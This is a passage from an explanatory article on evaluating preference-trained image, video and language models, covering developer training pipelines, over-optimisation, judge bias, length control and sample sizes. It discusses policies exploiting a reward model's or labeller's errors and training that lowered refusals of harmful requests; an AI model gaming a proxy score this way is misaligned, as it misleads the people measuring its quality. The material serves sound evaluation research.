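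Short segments also make automatic labelling practical. Labels from OpenAI's o3 matched human choices 70% of the time on one-second segments but only 53% on whole clips, barely better than chance. Taking a majority vote over its segment labels raised the whole-clip match rate to 71%.

Other researchers avoid comparing two generated clips. *RealDPO* (2025) builds its preference data around real videos of human actions, and *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) uses real videos as winners and edited copies as losers. Making edited copies doesn't require generating videos or hiring annotators, but the copies have the same weakness as losers made by damaging images.

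DPO doesn't inherently reduce motion, and reward-driven training can increase it too much. In *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised the motion score of the video model Wan2.2 by 12.5 points but made its videos less consistent, less smooth and less attractive.

### What developers of large image and video models do

Several technical reports describe a sequence of methods instead of a single choice, usually with DPO before reinforcement learning. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains the order by cost. DPO is computationally efficient, so the developers used it for the larger share of preference training and kept GRPO, which must generate and score new images, for small refinements. (The report calls DPO "online" in one sentence and "offline" in the next, another example of how loosely papers use these words.)

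The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) used DPO with broad, general prompts and GRPO with a compact set of prompts for text inside images, such as posters and product labels. The GRPO prompts were meant to concentrate the training budget on legible text, a known weakness of diffusion models.

The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives the most informative reason: reward models couldn't reliably judge fine differences in motion. For text-to-video, the developers generated several clips for each of roughly 10,000 prompts with a fine-tuned checkpoint, had people compare them, and ran offline DPO. They then used online reinforcement learning to improve visual quality and the match to the prompt. For image-to-video, where they describe the motion errors as less complex, they used only online reinforcement learning.

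Other developers combine training stages differently. *Wan-Image* (2026) combines DPO with three reward-driven methods, each meant to strengthen different qualities, and reports win scores 15% to 50% above the fine-tuned model's. The video model SkyReels-V2 went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO aimed at motion, according to the survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025). *TeleBoost* (2026) found that all later training depended heavily on the quality of the supervised model, so its developers put substantial effort into that stage.

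Papers repeatedly report limits of reward models. *RealDPO* warns that a video reward model can keep giving high scores while people see quality decline. It adds that online methods must decode every clip into pixels before scoring it. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), training with human feedback greatly improved visual and motion quality but only modestly improved how well videos matched the prompt. The paper attributes the smaller gain to an inaccurate reward model for prompt matching.

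These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but weaker evidence that the order of the stages is right, because they mostly give results for the whole sequence. A fair test would also run the stages in reverse or use the full budget on one of them. The reasoning behind the order is still sensible, since human comparisons are most useful where automatic judges fail, and fresh samples are most useful where a judge can score them reliably.

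### The cases side by side

| Case | What replaces the exact probability | Source of the outputs | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | Lower bound from 8 masked copies | Internal pairs, partly from other models | Offline | GSM8K: 78.6 → 83.3 |
| ELBO-KTO | Lower bound from 4 or 8 masked copies | Public responses marked good or bad | Offline | Beat LLaDA in 62% and 66% of comparisons |
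| MoMPNN (proteins) | Average over a few random orders | The model's own sequences, ranked by property | Semi-online | Predicted solubility: 0.719 → 0.884 |
| P²-DPO (images and text) | Nothing; the exact probability is available | The reference model's answers to altered images | Offline | POPE: 85.1 → 87.4 |
| DenseDPO (video) | Denoising error for each second | The model's own clips, started from real videos | Offline | Motion score of 84.7, against 72.6 with ordinary DPO |
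| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text-to-video | Denoising error in the DPO stage | The model's own clips, compared by people | Offline DPO, then online reinforcement learning | Fewer motion errors after DPO |

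## Checking whether the trained model is better

A model can get worse while its training loss falls, its reward scores rise and even its win rate improves. Different checks catch different failures, and the earliest can run during training.

### Logging winner and loser separately

The DPO loss can fall even as winners become less likely, so a developer should plot winners and losers separately, using log-probabilities for a language model and denoising errors for a diffusion model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also logging the KL divergence, preference accuracy on held-out pairs, and the examples with extreme rewards.

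The log should also cover held-out pairs, because *DPO-Shift* found that both probabilities fall on test data as well as training data. It should show the spread of changes across winners as well as the average, because the average doesn't move if half the winners gain 10 units of log-probability and the other half lose 10. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual winners and found that many had become far less likely after a single pass through the data.

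For diffusion models, each measurement should reuse the same steps and noise, so that changes in the curves come only from changes in the weights. It also helps to generate images from the same prompts and random seeds at every checkpoint. Fu and colleagues show samples from every 500 updates beneath their error curves, so readers can compare the rising errors with the images.

### When more training makes the model worse

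Over-optimisation is the stage at which a higher proxy score (the score that training optimises) comes with lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for human labels at every step. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers to label the data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

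DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own after one pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints.

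For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs did best in the first quarter of the pass and got worse from there. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. The win rates fitted a formula from Gao and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

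The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the pattern in DPO "identical" to that in reinforcement learning, which is too strong because most of these experiments used one summarisation dataset and fairly small models.

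The training statistics couldn't locate the peak. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. One reason is that the loss doesn't measure how much probability moves to responses nobody judged. If two responses are compared twice and each wins once, the loss is lowest whenever the policy treats them equally, even if it gives nearly all its probability to a third response.

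When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the fall in the winners' implicit reward, win rate again rose before it declined. Because some of that fall came with better summaries, a drop in the winners' probability isn't enough to locate the peak either. A practical way to find it is to save a checkpoint at least every quarter of a pass and have a judge compare the checkpoints.

The KL penalty seems to matter more in online training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced it with a reward for entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, every run with the entropy reward over-optimised and failed to beat the supervised model. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. These were single runs, and they used a reinforcement-learning method,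 so they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

Not every imperfect proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. A proxy's errors do harm when they favour outputs that training can easily produce.

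### A judge that didn't label the pairs

If one reward model labels the training pairs and also grades the result, the grade rewards the policy for exploiting that model's errors. The final judge should therefore have taken no part in labelling. Using a different version of the labelling model isn't enough. For example, GPT-4 supplied the original ratings in UltraFeedback, so a GPT-4 Turbo judge may share some of the preferences the policy learned from those ratings.

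Judges can also favour their own family of models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) measured models' alignment by how well they judged answers. A version of GPT-4o ranked second when GPT-4o's preferences were the standard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when Claude's were. Using judges from two developers reduces this risk, especially if the training data came from one of them.

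### What the image scorers learned

Most of the image results above rely on four scorers. Each takes an image and returns a number, but they learned from different data.

| Scorer | Training data | Uses the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Over 500,000 choices between generated images by users of the Pick-a-Pic web app | Yes |
| HPSv2 | About 798,000 choices on 434,000 image pairs, from several generators and real photographs | Yes |
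| ImageReward | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, with prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion | Yes |
| Aesthetic score | Ratings of how attractive single images are, including photographs and generated images | No |

The aesthetic score can't detect a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. PickScore can, but it is a weak test of a model trained on Pick-a-Pic, because both learned from choices made on the same web app. If the app's users favour saturated colours more than other people do, preference training would make the images more saturated and raise their PickScore. A higher PickScore shows that the model learned the preferences in the dataset, which other people may not share.

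Testing on Pick-a-Pic prompts makes this worse. SePPO's narrow lead over SPIN-Diffusion comes from such a test. Yuan and colleagues found that PickScore agrees well with people, but they checked this on Pick-a-Pic pairs, which favour PickScore.

HPSv2 and ImageReward are better tests here because other people supplied their labels. Blind human comparisons on new prompts are better still. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes public arenas where users vote between images from anonymous models, but notes that the mix of prompts can bias the rankings and hide particular weaknesses. A developer comparing two checkpoints can run a small private version, using the same prompts for both and randomising the left-right order.

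### AlpacaEval 2.0 and length control

On each AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.

Judges tend to favour longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term)

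Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the formula, they set the length difference to zero and average the predictions. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2, φ is 0.6 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The correction then lowers the predicted win probability from 66% to 55%.

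To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for either concise or detailed answers. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, length control also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length-controlled scores are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's score between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. That range is wider than many of the gains papers report for new losses. The correction also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) finds that length sways judges through the amount of information in an answer, and proposes comparing answers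 of similar length instead.

### Arena-Hard and its changing judges

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo rate their quality and took two from each of 250 topics. A judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, originally a GPT-4 model from March 2023. The judge writes its own solution first, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It compares each pair in both orders because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

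Style control is an optional correction that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

Strong models now score so highly on the original Arena-Hard-Auto that it has little room to measure improvement. MaPPO's largest model won about 90% of its comparisons there. Version 2.0 uses new prompts, mainly on coding and mathematics, and a stronger baseline, o3-mini. It is also ageing, as LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page dates the latest data to May 2025.

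The choice of judge can determine the ranking. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that with GPT-4.1 as judge, OpenAI models took the top seven places on version 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although people on Chatbot Arena ranked the two 1st and 34th. The official configuration uses Gemini 2.5 as judge, which *RLBFF* finds much less biased towards itself.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, found a more troubling effect of changing the judge. They used GPT-4.1 to regrade the Llama 3 8B models that SimPO's developers had released, because OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged earlier results.

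| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| IPO | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 |

With the new judge, every preference-trained model scored below the one with no preference training. Qu and colleagues report the opposite for the same base model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where supervised fine-tuning scored 6.8 and DPO scored 19.2. They conclude that the new judge's scores may not be comparable with older ones. The older judge may also have rewarded a style that models learned from preference training. Human verdicts on these answers are needed to tell which judge is more accurate.

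Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same Arena-Hard answers at temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. The rate was 43% for prompts that another run had scored as exact ties and about 5% for those at the two widest margins. Anyone using such a judge to label training pairs should rerun it on near-ties, since those labels are the most likely to flip.

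Papers also use the same benchmark name for different set-ups. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) replaces both the baseline and the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 with versions of GPT-4o, so its scores aren't comparable with standard ones. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* finds that alignment benchmarks, especially AlpacaEval, now agree less with Chatbot Arena than they did at release.

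### Loss of variety

A win rate can't detect a loss of variety, because the judge sees only one answer per prompt. The training objective itself causes some of this loss. As β gets smaller, the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, so a slight bias in the scores against one style can almost eliminate it, even if it is as good as the others.

Next-token choices became less varied in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and images from SAIL looked alike. Both results are signs of this loss of variety, but neither measures how many different ideas or compositions a user would lose.

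Entropy alone is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a model that produces nonsense also has high entropy. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimised ones. A better check is to draw perhaps 16 outputs per prompt before and after training, measure how similar they are, and have people review some of them.

For tasks with checkable answers, accuracy over several attempts reveals the loss. Two models might both get 50% of single attempts right. If one has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, then with eight independent attempts it solves 99.6% of them at least once. If the other always solves the same half and never the rest, it stays at 50%.

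### Lost skills and safety

Preference data rarely cover everything the starting model could do, so developers should repeat tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and compare the results with those of the starting model and rival methods. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO weakened mathematics and reasoning. It links this to likelihood displacement, which can be especially harmful when only a few responses are correct. But *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found only minor changes on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the MaPPO experiments, DPO hurt one model's mathematics and helped another's, so results from one model don't reliably predict results from another.

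A safety evaluation should measure both how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Both are needed because a model can improve on either by getting worse on the other. Refusal of harmful requests needs testing even when the model is trained to refuse them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, such training cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

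Each harmful prompt needs several samples, because a model that refuses 99% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. The corresponding tests for an image model count unsafe images from harmful prompts and from ordinary ones.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the new model truly wins 53% of comparisons with the old one. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the power of the test), and a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the models are equal. The number of independent comparisons is

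n = [1.96 · √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.53 × 0.47)]² / (0.53 − 0.50)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference from 50% is squared, the number of comparisons needed rises quickly as the advantage gets smaller.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

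With simple win-or-lose verdicts, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would detect a true win rate of 53% only about 40% of the time, and Arena-Hard's 500 would detect it about 27% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample, because the two verdicts concern the same answers. Because of ties, getting 2,200 decisive verdicts would take about 2,700 prompts at the 18.5% tie rate in Yorke's default set-up.

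Sample size also limits what human studies can detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates that a study needs 395 decisive judgements to detect a win rate of about 58% with 90% power.

The two models should also be compared directly with each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that a single score per model mispredicts how often one model beats another when the two are related, as two versions of one checkpoint would be. In its simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 points. Votes comparing the models with other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected.

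Testing on more prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Çağatan and Akgün left out a dialogue dataset after DPO failed to beat supervised fine-tuning on it and results varied widely between runs. Confirming a small gain therefore requires several training runs with different random seeds.

Choosing settings by their scores on the test prompts also inflates the measured gain. If 20 equally good settings were each tested independently on 805 prompts, the best would appear about three points better than it is. The final comparison should use prompts that were not used to choose the settings or the checkpoint.

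### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Margin grows while winners and losers both become much less likely | Squeezing effect | Sample from the model and track the probability of its most likely responses |
| Both denoising errors rise | The push against the loser also harms the winner | Repeat a short run with a weaker loser gradient, using the same prompts and seeds |
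| Loss keeps falling but the win rate peaked early | Over-optimisation | Judge checkpoints from each quarter of the pass, then repeat with a larger β |
| Labelling model's score rises but an independent judge's doesn't | The policy exploits the labeller's errors | Read the highest-scoring outputs |
| Raw win rate rises but the length-controlled one doesn't | Longer answers | Compare answers of similar length |
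| PickScore rises but HPSv2 and ImageReward don't | The model learned preferences specific to Pick-a-Pic | Run blind human comparisons on new prompts |
| Two judges disagree about which model is better | Self-preference or a taste for one style | Apply style control and ask people about the disputed prompts |
| Accuracy holds on one attempt but falls over several | Lost variety | Count the distinct solutions in 16 samples per problem |
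| Chat scores rise but mathematics gets worse | Displacement, or chat data that don't reward correctness | Check winners' probabilities on mathematics pairs, then add mathematics prompts |
| Refusals of harmful requests fall after safety training | Probability moved from refusals to harmful answers | Retrain without the pairs whose two responses are most alike |
| The gain is three points or less | Chance, or one lucky training run | Run about 2,200 direct comparisons and train again with new seeds |
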